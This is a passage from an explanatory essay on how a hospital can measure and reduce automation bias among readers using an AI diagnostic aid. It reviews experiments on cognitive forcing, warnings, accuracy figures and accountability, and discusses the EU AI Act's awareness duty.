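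Equal rates are only weak evidence of a general advice effect. With so few cases, the true rates for wrong advice could easily differ by 10 points in either direction. Readers also tend to ask for a second opinion when they are unsure, and being unsure should make them follow advice more often. If they follow the aid just as often on easier scans, the aid may be influencing them more than a colleague would.

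The hospital can reduce this problem by having colleagues read a random sample of scans without seeing the first reader's answer, and then showing her their opinions. If readers still follow wrong advice from the aid more often than wrong advice from a colleague on similar scans, the cause could be the label or the way the aid delivers its advice. The hospital would still need a source comparison to separate the two.

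### Withholding the aid at random

A table of conflicts will miss many omission errors. When a reader moves on because the aid raised no alert, she may never form a first judgement for the aid to contradict. The hospital can find these errors by switching the aid off for randomly chosen cases.

The software should still process scans that are read with the aid off, so that the hospital can later identify the tumours the software would have missed. Otherwise the auditor would be comparing the tumours the aid missed, which are probably hard to see, with all the tumours in the other group. Readers must also know when the aid is off, or they will take the absence of flags to mean that the software found nothing.

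Suppose readers miss 18 of 50 tumours (36%) that the aid failed to flag, and 10 of 50 similar tumours (20%) when the aid is off. This suggests that the missing flag causes them to miss another 16 in every 100. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 33 percentage points. The hospital would need about 120 such tumours in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. If the aid flags most tumours, collecting that many could take years, so several hospitals may have to pool their records.

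Withholding a good aid can harm patients. Suppose the aid flags 850 of every 1,000 tumours, and readers miss only 5% of those it flags. With the aid, they would miss about 97 of the 1,000, including the extra ones they miss because the aid didn't flag them. Without it, they would miss 200. The hospital can avoid most of this harm by recording the reader's first decision for the audit, then showing her the aid's output and letting her revise that decision. However, readers who know that their work will be checked against the aid may look less carefully, which would make the effect of a missing flag seem smaller than it is.

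A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, has used random withholding in real decisions. A risk-assessment formula produced a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in a random selection. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 1,900 hearings at which a judge either released an arrested person on a promise to return or required a cash deposit.

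The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge saw it and in 70% of the cases where the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points (with a standard error of 2), so the 75.5% rate alone could overstate how much the judge relied on it.

In the trial, seeing the formula's recommendations mainly changed which defendants the judge required to pay bail. When the formula recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52% after seeing it. When the formula recommended release, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 11% after seeing it. The overall share required to pay hardly changed, at about a quarter, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the accuracy of the decisions. The trial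 did not test advice from a person, so the judge might have responded the same way to a probation officer.

### Not looking, or looking and deferring

Once the hospital has found commission errors, its log of the evidence readers opened can help explain them. Readers may have opened the earlier scans in only three of the 12 cases where they followed wrong advice, but in 60 of the 68 where they resisted it. Nine of the errors would then look like weak automation bias, where readers don't check the evidence, and three like strong automation bias, where they check it but defer to the advice anyway.

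The difference between 3 of 12 and 60 of 68 does not prove that opening the scans protected anyone, because readers who already doubted the advice may have opened them to confirm their doubts. Randomly withholding the aid gives a better test. If readers open the earlier scans in 80% of cases when the aid is off and 50% when it is on, the aid is making them look less. Records of second opinions can help to show whether a colleague's advice has the same effect, if they also log whether readers opened the earlier scans.

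A click is an imperfect sign of attention. A reader may open a scan for two seconds and take nothing in, or study evidence already on the screen without clicking. The log should therefore record how long each item stayed open. It should also record how long the item took to load and how many patients were waiting, so that an auditor can tell whether the reader had time to check.

### Overriding the aid for some people and not others

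People may also use the same aid differently depending on whom they are judging. Suppose readers override the aid's "no biopsy" advice for 12% of patients who speak the local language but only 6% of those who need an interpreter. They may be relying more on the aid when taking a history is harder. But the difference could be justified if the aid is more accurate for patients who need an interpreter, or if fewer of them have a worrying history.

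The hospital should check how many tumours readers missed in each group when they accepted the aid's advice of "no biopsy". It should also check whether readers override colleagues' advice in the same pattern, because they may take less care with patients who need an interpreter, whether the advice comes from the aid or a colleague.

Small samples produce large gaps between groups by chance. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole to people described in short profiles. Participants decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap in accuracy between white and African-American candidates, ignoring its direction. The average gap fell from 26.6 points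 alone to 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with charts as well, and the researchers concluded that the charts had made decisions fairer.

But the gap should shrink as the number of cases grows, even if nobody is biased. Participants were right about 60% of the time. Someone with that accuracy for both groups would, by chance, show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 cases, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged the unequal numbers of cases harmless, but these figures are so close to their results that the experiment provides little evidence of bias or of its reduction. A hospital that calculates a gap for each reader will make the same mistake unless it compares equal numbers of cases or works out how large a gap chance would produce.

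### Inserting test cases

A good aid rarely gives wrong advice, so a hospital may wait a long time to learn how its readers handle such errors. It can find out sooner by adding old scans with known diagnoses, some paired with wrong advice, to the daily list. Including scans with tumours that the aid actually missed also lets the hospital test for omission errors.

The choice of test cases can bias the result. If wrong advice always accompanies difficult scans, the auditor will blame the advice for errors that the difficulty caused. The hospital should instead randomly assign right or wrong advice to each test scan, so that different readers see the same scan with different recommendations. Invented errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so *Stuck on Suggestions* used a working AI system to show participants realistic mistakes.

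Test cases also change how reliable the aid appears. If it gives wrong advice on 50 of 1,000 real cases and the hospital adds 20 test cases with wrong advice, the error rate rises from 5% to nearly 7%. Readers who notice may start checking more than usual. To keep the rate at 5%, the hospital would also have to add 380 test cases with correct advice. The 400 test cases together would increase the readers' workload by 40%.

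Ethical concerns also limit the use of test cases. They take readers' time away from patients, and if one leaves the reading list, somebody could book an unnecessary biopsy. The software should therefore intercept any order that follows from a test case and immediately tell the reader that the case was a test. The hospital should also tell staff in advance that the list will contain test cases, but not which ones they are. Readers may still recognise them, for example because the image comes from a scanner the hospital no longer owns.

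The results give only a rough estimate of any one reader's error rate. If a reader follows wrong advice in 3 of 20 test cases, her true rate could be from about 3% to 38%. A hospital that disciplined her on that basis would mostly be punishing bad luck, and would give her colleagues a reason to concentrate on spotting test cases rather than tumours.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

The simplest published measure of automation bias is how often people's decisions match the advice. Daish and colleagues used this measure in their parole experiment, counting agreement with the AI whether or not the AI was right. Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9% of cases without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

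This measure was less misleading in their experiment than it would be at work, because they made half the recommendations right for each kind of candidate. Someone who ignored the AI would have agreed with it about half the time, so the AI seems to have influenced somewhat under 10% of decisions. In a hospital with a good aid and good readers, the readers would agree with the aid most of the time without seeing its advice.

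Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, make the same objection to plain agreement. They analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four studies, which covered knee scans, heart tracings, spinal X-rays and endoscopy. The clinicians recorded an answer before seeing the AI's. Their final decisions matched the AI's in 71% of knee scan cases and 72% of spinal X-ray cases, but they had changed their answer to match it in only 3% of knee scan cases, compared with 19% of X-ray cases.

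### Ratios of errors

Campagner and colleagues sort cases into eight patterns, according to whether the first judgement, the advice and the final decision were each right or wrong. Their measure of automation bias compares the two patterns in which the first judgement was right and the advice was wrong. It divides the odds that a person gives up the right answer by the odds that she keeps it, with both odds calculated over all cases. The result is usually close to the number of right answers given up divided by the number kept, which in the log of 1,000 cases is 12 divided by 68, or about 0.2.

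The researchers treat a value well above 1 as evidence of automation bias, and a value near or below 1 as no significant sign of it. But the value is 1 when people give up half of their right answers after receiving wrong advice, regardless of how much reliance is justified. Readers who gave up 45% of them without good reason would therefore show no significant sign of bias. The researchers also don't apply the threshold consistently, since they call the value of 0.30 for heart tracings "particularly high" and a suggestion of over-reliance.

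The threshold also produced a misleading result in a study of ear infections. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish doctors and medical students. Participants classified each photograph as a normal ear, fluid behind the eardrum or an acute infection. They then saw the same photographs with the output of a fictitious AI system, which was wrong about three of them. Nobody told them in advance that the system was fictitious.

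When participants had initially been right and the AI was wrong, they ended with a wrong answer 174 times and a right one 148 times, a ratio of 1.2. Those 174 errors are 54% of such conflicts but 3.2% of all 5,439 decisions. The 54% could differ from half by chance, especially since it depends on only three photographs.

The most experienced doctors' accuracy on the three photographs fell from 56% to 36% once they saw the AI's advice, the largest drop in percentage points of any group. Their ratio was 0.9, and Hedman and colleagues still conclude that they "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". The medical students had the highest ratio, 1.4, but a smaller drop in accuracy.

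A second ratio measures how often people reject right advice. It was 0.94, which indicates no problem by the same rule. But participants kept a wrong answer despite right advice 746 times, more than four times as often as they gave up a right answer after wrong advice. When only the participant or the AI was right, the AI was right in 83% of cases. If participants had always followed the AI, they would have gained about twice as many right answers as they did. The two ratios therefore suggest that participants relied on the AI too much, although the counts show that they mostly relied on it too little. Participants may still have been reasonable to hesitate, since they had no figure for the AI's accuracy.

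The study also shows why an auditor needs to know how often people change their answers anyway. Participants changed 284 right answers to wrong ones even though the AI had agreed with them, about 9% of such cases. Some of the 174 errors would presumably have happened without wrong advice too, particularly as the three photographs were harder than the rest. (Participants got 41% of them right unaided, compared with 67% of the others.)

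But the 284 may be too high. The counts give an overall accuracy with the AI of 70%, while Hedman and colleagues report 75%. The counts for wrong advice match the accuracy they report, so the mistake is probably in the counts for right advice. Correcting it could reduce the 746 to about 500, still nearly three times the 174.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Often a decision determines whether anyone can find out if it was right. The hospital knows the result of every biopsy, but not how many tumours its readers missed among patients they sent home. In the court, nobody could know how people required to pay bail would have behaved if released on a promise, so nobody could count how often bail was unnecessary. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomly withholding the algorithm's recommendations in some cases can still reveal whether they reduced errors.

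Suppose the hospital shows the aid for 10,000 patients and withholds it for another 10,000:

| | Aid shown | Aid withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsies that found cancer | 700 | 620 |
| Needless biopsies | 800 | 780 |
| Missed cancers | unknown | unknown |

Because the hospital assigned patients at random, both groups should contain about the same number of cancers. Even without knowing that number, we can infer that the aid prevented about 80 missed cancers, because readers found 80 more with it. Chance alone could shift this estimate by about 70 in either direction. The aid also caused about 20 needless biopsies. The method assumes that showing the aid affects patients only through the reader's decision. It would fail if, for example, readers told some patients about the aid's advice and those patients then went to another hospital.

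If the truth never emerges, the hospital can still measure how much the advice moves people. Campagner and colleagues propose an Influence Index, which is the agreement between the AI and the final decision minus the agreement between the AI and the first judgement, after correcting both for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.27 for spinal X-rays, 0.18 for heart tracings, 0.13 for endoscopy and zero for knee scans. (The zero is doubtful, because every subgroup they report for knee scans has a value between 0.03 and 0.18.)

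Readers agreed with the aid in 800 of the 1,000 logged cases before seeing its advice and in 872 afterwards, assuming they never changed an answer the aid had agreed with. If readers and the aid each recommend a biopsy for half of patients, they would agree on 50% of cases by chance. Agreement corrected for chance is then (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60 before the advice and (0.872 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.74 after it, so the index is 0.14. If they each recommend a biopsy for only 20% of patients, chance agreement is 68%, and the same 72 switches give an index of about 0.23. A department that orders few biopsies can therefore seem more influenced by the aid than one that orders many, even if its readers switch equally often.

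The index also doesn't show whether the AI's influence is good or bad. Campagner and colleagues describe X-rays and heart tracings as benefiting most from the AI because they scored high, but readers who adopt wrong advice could also produce a high score. A hospital can safely use the index to check whether the aid sways readers more than colleagues do, as long as it compares the same readers on similar cases. The comparison would not show whether the aid sways them too much.

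To judge that, the hospital can ask a panel of experts to decide a random sample of the disputed cases, using evidence the reader did not have. Hedman and colleagues used the judgements of two general practitioners and an ear specialist as the correct answers. These experts also saw clinical data and the results of a test of how the eardrum moved. The panel should not see the aid's advice, because its members may follow the same wrong recommendation as the reader and record her error as a correct decision.

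## Choosing a remedy that fits the cause

Once a hospital knows which errors its readers make, it has to prevent them without losing the benefit of the aid. Different remedies suit different origins:

| Origin | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Label effect | Show how accurate the aid and colleagues are on each type of case; practise with feedback that includes the aid's errors; correct beliefs about machines |
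| Delivery effect | Make clear what silence means; make contrary evidence quick to check; vary the checking routine; hold readers accountable for accuracy |
| General advice effect | Judge before seeing the advice; consider why it might be wrong; allow more time; add an independent second reader |

A remedy can reduce commission errors and still increase the total number of errors. In the log of 1,000 cases, readers switched to the aid's answer 60 times when it was right and 12 times when it was wrong. If a remedy made them half as likely to switch in both situations, it would prevent 6 errors and cause 30. An auditor who counted only commission errors would miss the 30 new ones.

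Many researchers count errors in this one-sided way. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants and found that the most common measure of automation bias was agreement with wrong advice. Time also matters, because an extra 30 seconds on each of 1,000 cases adds up to more than eight hours, while 30 seconds on only the 200 disagreements takes less than two.

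### Judging before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested *cognitive forcing functions*, interface features that stop people from accepting advice automatically. According to Romeo and Conti, one group had to ask for the AI's advice, another had to wait for it, and a third made a decision alone and could then revise it. Two more groups saw the advice immediately, one with an explanation and the other with a statement of the AI's uncertainty. A final group had no AI.

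People in the forcing groups followed wrong advice less often than people who got explanations or statements of uncertainty, but these groups performed about equally well when the advice was right. The remedy therefore seems to have made people more selective rather than simply more sceptical.

However, participants trusted and liked the forcing designs less, although they performed better with them. The designs also mainly helped people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning that they enjoy thinking hard. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Busy hospital staff may look for ways around these designs.

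Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, with 373 participants. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by an AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. These designs may therefore be least effective for people who tend not to check the AI's recommendations.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested the timing of advice in three experiments. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer at once in some blocks and only on request in others. They requested it in 27% of cases, and their overall accuracy was about the same either way. When the AI was right, they were slightly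 less accurate if they had to ask for its answer.

In the third experiment, 86 people worked under three conditions. They had no advice, saw it at once, or gave a first answer and saw the AI's only if it disagreed with theirs. Both kinds of advice improved accuracy, but there was no significant difference between them. The types of error did differ:

| Share of all decisions | Advice shown at once | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
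|---|---|---|
| Final answer wrong, AI right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Final answer wrong, AI wrong | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but also lead people to reject more correct advice. Their figures support this only for cases in which people saw the advice. In those cases, people followed 16% of wrong advice when it was delayed, compared with 28% when it appeared at once. They rejected 41% of correct advice when it was delayed, compared with 6% when it appeared at once. This is not a fair comparison, because only people who had already disagreed with the AI saw the delayed advice.

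The result reverses when errors are counted as a share of all decisions. With delayed advice, people made fewer errors when the AI was right and more when it was wrong. In 1.9% of decisions, their first answer matched the AI's wrong answer, so nothing appeared on the screen to make them reconsider. But in each condition, each person saw only three pairs that the AI got wrong, so the figures for wrong advice are imprecise.

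This design probably took only a little more time, because people had to answer twice in only about 15% of cases. In a hospital where readers normally go straight to the aid's recommendation, the main extra work would be forming a first judgement on every scan.

Other trials comparing judgements made before and after seeing an AI's advice also found a trade-off. Romeo and Conti describe one by Agudo and others in which people who saw the AI's suggestion before judging were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In another, by Cabitza and others, showing the AI's advice first made diagnoses more accurate overall but also made wrong advice more influential. When doctors judged first, some clung to their own answer. If an aid is much better than its users, making them judge first could therefore lose more right answers than it saves.

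### Second readers, more time and the opposite case

A first judgement cannot help when the reader and the aid make the same mistake. To catch that mistake, the hospital needs someone who has seen neither the aid's output nor the first reader's decision.

A second reading of all 1,000 scans would take 50 hours at three minutes each. The hospital could save most of that time by checking only the 72 cases in which the reader switched to the aid's answer. If the second reader is right 75% of the time, whatever the aid said, she will dispute 9 of the 12 wrong switches and 15 of the 60 right ones. A third reader with the same accuracy who settled these disputes would correct about 7 errors and introduce about 4.

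The hospital would gain three right answers for nearly five hours' work. It might gain none, since scans that are hard for one reader tend to be hard for others. Second readings are more worthwhile when a mistake would do serious harm or the second reader is much better than the first. Checking only switches would also miss the omission errors that readers make when the aid gives no alert.

More time seems to help people resist wrong advice, as it did in the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues on predicting students' results. Romeo and Conti describe a later experiment by Cao and others that varied the time before and after the advice separately. People trusted their own judgement more when they had longer to look at the case first, and the AI's answer influenced them more when they had less time to decide afterwards. The effects were weaker in tasks that required logical reasoning.

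It is less clear that extra time makes people better at telling good advice from bad. In *Bias in the Loop*, people checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. After adjustment for other differences, those who took longer missed fewer of the AI's errors but also rejected more of its correct figures. They were more accurate overall, but they may have been more careful to begin with. If a hospital has extra time for only some scans, it should use that time for scans where readers are unsure or disagree with the aid.

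Considering the opposite means asking what would be true if the advice were wrong. Doctors do something similar when a checklist requires an alternative diagnosis before they settle on one. Considering the opposite could counter anchoring if people anchor because a suggested answer brings to mind evidence that fits it, since they would then have to look for evidence that does not fit.

According to *An Experimental Comparison*, Buçinca and colleagues asked people why the AI might be wrong, but Romeo and Conti's account of the experiment lists no such condition. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for this remedy. *AI Watchdog* describes a related finding, that people judged better when an AI framed its assessments as questions than when it gave causal explanations or no feedback.

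Asking readers to challenge only the aid's advice would also push them towards keeping their first answer. The hospital could instead ask readers for the best evidence against each answer whenever they disagree with the aid. At 30 seconds per answer, this would take a little over three hours for the 200 disagreements in the log.

### Explanations and quick checks

Developers often respond to over-reliance by having the aid explain its advice. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations can make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Their review covers only work on automation bias or over-reliance, so it provides little evidence on whether explanations help people who reject good advice. The broader review by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations made no significant difference to the performance of people working with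 AI.

Romeo and Conti's review describes an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and others in which radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps marking the areas that had influenced the AI. The heatmaps seemed to help when the AI was right and to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong, perhaps because radiologists concentrated on the marked areas. But the researchers found no significant difference overall. Other experiments in the review suggest that simple explanations can encourage unjustified trust and complex ones can overload people.

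Explanations are more useful when they make the advice easier to check. A heatmap can show that the aid responded to a particular shadow, but not that the shadow has stayed the same for six years. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong suggestions only if checking became easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI. It also describes a comparison in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while showing sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones.

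The hospital should therefore put the earlier scan beside the new one before it pays for written explanations. This could also save time if readers already open the earlier scan. But quick access to evidence helps only people who can interpret it. In *Bias in the Loop*, people caught 82% of the AI's spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions.

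The effort of disagreeing with an aid also affects how often people do it. *Bias in the Loop* required half of its participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. This made them miss more of the AI's errors but also reject fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after adjusting for personal characteristics and time spent. The abstract mentions only the increase in missed errors, which makes the requirement look worse than it was.

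A hospital that demands a written reason only when readers overrule the aid should expect them to overrule it less often, whether the aid is right or wrong. Asking for a short reason whenever a reader and the aid disagree, whatever the reader finally decides, would take longer but would not favour the aid.

### Silence, routine and accountability

When an aid flags nothing, the software could show either "scan processed, nothing flagged" or "scan not processed", so that readers don't mistake a technical failure for an all-clear. But the first message might reassure readers and make them check even less. It should therefore appear only after the reader has recorded her own finding, and it should include the share of tumours that the aid misses.

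In the example of 1,000 patients and an aid that is right on 85% of scans, the aid flags nothing for 780 patients, 15 of whom have a tumour. If recording a finding cut the share of these tumours that readers miss from 36% to 20%, the share they miss with the aid off, it would prevent two or three missed tumours. Recording findings for all 780 patients, at 20 seconds a scan, would take a little over four hours, which seems reasonable when a missed tumour can be fatal.

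Varying the routine is a more speculative remedy. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people monitored a system better when its reliability varied. A hospital should not make its aid worse to keep readers alert, but it could vary what they have to do. For example, the software could require a measurement before showing its recommendation on a random one in ten scans, which readers could not identify until they opened them. Readers might still be careful only on those scans, so the hospital should measure their errors on the others.

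Making people accountable for their decisions has had mixed results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found lower rates of automation bias among participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The pilots may already have felt responsible for flying safely.

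In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable. Accountability may have made them check the aid more, but with so few students the result is only suggestive.

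Accountability can also slow decisions. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, people who expected to justify their strategy took longer to decide, shared more resources with an AI partner and did worse individually, although the partner did better. They were sharing resources rather than taking advice, so the result may not apply to a reader using a decision aid.

Telling people that they are responsible may not be enough. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Kupfer and others on choosing job applicants, in which telling participants that they were responsible did not make them check an AI's recommendations more thoroughly, but telling them about possible AI errors did. In *Bias in the Loop*, a small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.

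The errors readers make also depend on what the hospital holds them accountable for. They will order more needless biopsies if it investigates only missed tumours, and follow more of the aid's wrong advice if it investigates only decisions that overruled the aid. A fair review would sample both kinds of decision and judge them on the evidence available at the time.

### Warnings, accuracy figures and practice

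Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether a warning could protect people from an AI's errors and stop them from repeating those errors afterwards. They reused their tissue-sample task, in which the AI was always wrong about one kind of sample and was later switched off.

In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group heard that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third heard neither. (The AI was actually wrong 16.7% of the time.) In the next two, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, a general message warned some participants that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the samples on which the AI was wrong, with the "20% wrong" group counted as warned in the first experiment:

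| Experiment | With the AI: warned | With the AI: not warned | Afterwards: warned | Afterwards: not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| 2 | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| 3 | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment. In the third, the difference while people had the AI was small and could be due to chance. Across both experiments combined, the warning reduced misclassifications with the AI by about 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 16). Even with the warning, people in the third experiment did much worse than a group that had never used the AI, which misclassified 4% of these samples in the first phase.

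Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning reduced the carry-over of the AI's bias. They base this on how each group compared afterwards with the unaided group, which had never used the AI: the unwarned group differed from it significantly, and the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. The warned group's 15% was midway between the unwarned group's 24% and the unaided group's 6%, so the result is consistent with either a partial benefit or no benefit.

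The researchers also recommend stating the AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. In the first experiment, people who heard "80% correct" misclassified 20% of the critical samples, while those who heard "20% wrong" misclassified 13%. That difference was not significant, so the evidence for this wording is weak.

The warnings had little effect on samples where the AI was right, so they did not cause noticeable aversion. But this task was easy enough that people got nearly everything right without the AI, so they could tell when it was wrong. On a difficult scan, a warned reader may be unable to tell good advice from bad and may reject both.

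The warnings also may not have worked by correcting people's beliefs. In the first experiment, the group with no information gave the most accurate average estimate of the AI's error rate, at 22%, but followed its wrong advice most often. People who heard "20% wrong" estimated 27%. The message may have prompted them to look more carefully, and a similar warning about a colleague might have had the same effect.

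An accuracy figure for each type of case would be more useful than a general warning. Suppose three-quarters of a hospital's images come from its new scanner and the rest from its old one, and the aid is right on 95% of the new scanner's images and 55% of the old one's. Its overall accuracy is then 85%. If a reader is right 75% of the time on both and makes independent errors, the aid is right in 86% of their disagreements about images from the new scanner but only 29% of those about images from the old one. Given only the overall figure, she would follow the aid in both cases, but with separate figures she could see that she should keep her own answer on images from the old scanner.

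Reading such a figure takes seconds, but the hospital would need enough cases of each type to calculate it reliably. The hospital should also show how accurate colleagues are on the same types of case. Otherwise readers may learn that the aid is often wrong about old images without learning that their colleagues are too.

Practice with feedback can correct the belief that an aid is better or worse than it is. Kokje and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people learned after each case whether they had been right. They relied more on the AI's advice when it repeatedly proved right. This could help people who reject a good aid, but it could also encourage complacency.

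Letting people see the aid fail has had mixed effects. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and others in which people who saw a system's weaknesses early on made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. In *Bias in the Loop*, starting with three wrong suggestions made no clear difference to how people handled the next seven, but nobody told them that the first three were wrong. Practice with an aid should therefore include feedback and a realistic mixture of right and wrong advice.

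Training in the task itself may help more than lessons about AI. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 210 nurses and doctors by Kücking and others, in which people trained in wound care were less likely to accept wrong AI advice about wounds. But the trained people may have differed from the others in other ways too. Dikmen and Burns provide better evidence that knowledge helps. In their experiment, giving non-experts relevant knowledge reduced their reliance on wrong predictions.

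### Treating the wrong cause

The reader in the earlier example anchors on her own estimate of 40% and moves only to 46% after seeing an equally accurate aid's estimate of 60%, though the best estimate is 50%. If the hospital warns her about machine errors and she then moves only to 42%, her distance from the best estimate doubles from 4 points to 8.

The warning also would not stop her from anchoring on the previous patient's figure if it were still on her screen. It would not stop her from following a colleague's wrong advice either, because a warning about machines gives her no reason to check that colleague more carefully.

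Treating a general error as algorithm aversion can fail too. If the reader discounts everyone's advice, telling her that machines are impartial may have no effect. If it does persuade her, she may check the aid's advice less carefully while still undervaluing her colleagues' opinions.

Requiring readers to record their own answer before they see the aid's can also be the wrong remedy. It suits a reader who would otherwise start from the aid's figure, but a reader who already tends to stick to her own answer may be even less willing to change it after recording it. A hospital should first try any remedy on a random half of cases, counting how often readers follow the aid's advice when it is right and when it is wrong, and measuring how much extra time they take.

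### The European Union's awareness duty

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14(4)(b) requires providers, the organisations that develop or supply these systems, to enable overseers to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. It calls this automation bias and mentions no other psychological bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

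The duty does not yet apply. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the law gives the awareness duty only to providers, although *deployers*, the organisations that use the systems, control many causes of automation bias. A provider can redesign the screen and improve the instructions, but the hospital decides how many scans each reader examines. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should include making overseers aware of automation bias, but Article 26 does not say so explicitly.

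Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to issue a notice. The third experiment by Vicente and Matute shows that a notice may achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act should instead require measures that reduce over-reliance, since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

Their objection about over-correction is just as important. Because the Act names only automation bias, a provider may find it safer to design a system whose users reject too much advice than one whose users accept too much. Wrongly rejected advice would then harm the deployer and the people affected by its decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some human error in order to keep humans making the decisions. That reason is weaker in medicine, because a patient whose tumour is missed gains little from knowing that a person made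 the mistake.

There is still a good case for placing a duty on providers. They design the interface and usually know most about how their system fails, so they can readily report its accuracy for each type of case and explain what it means when the system raises no alert. An open-ended duty also allows different remedies in different workplaces, which makes sense while the evidence is so mixed. The better reform would be to keep the provider's duty, add an explicit duty for deployers, and require both to also address unjustified rejection of the system's advice.

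Breaches would be hard to prove, because awareness is a state of mind and it is rarely possible to tell from a single bad decision whether automation bias caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier think that recreating the conditions in an experiment would usually cost too much, so courts would probably depend on expert witnesses. The experts could examine what the provider had told overseers, or check the timing of decisions for signs of inattention.

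People sometimes also disagree about which decision was right. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider considers the system unfair if women's selection rate is less than 80% of men's. If it selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer might reasonably decide that these numbers are too small to show unfairness, and the provider's threshold does not determine whether the result breaks discrimination law.

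Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the occurrence of automation bias could itself be evidence that a provider or deployer had failed in its duty. A court would first have to establish that the overseer's reliance was unjustified, which an incorrect outcome does not prove. It would not have to show that people rely less on a colleague in the same situation, because the Act's definition covers over-reliance on an AI system either way. But if people would have relied as much on a colleague, greater awareness of automation bias might not have prevented the error.

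Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to the current state of research, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies. They consider testing each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard" but doubt lawmakers will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system. Any test a standard requires should count how often users reject correct advice as well as how often they accept wrong advice. Otherwise, a provider could pass it by making users distrust a good system.
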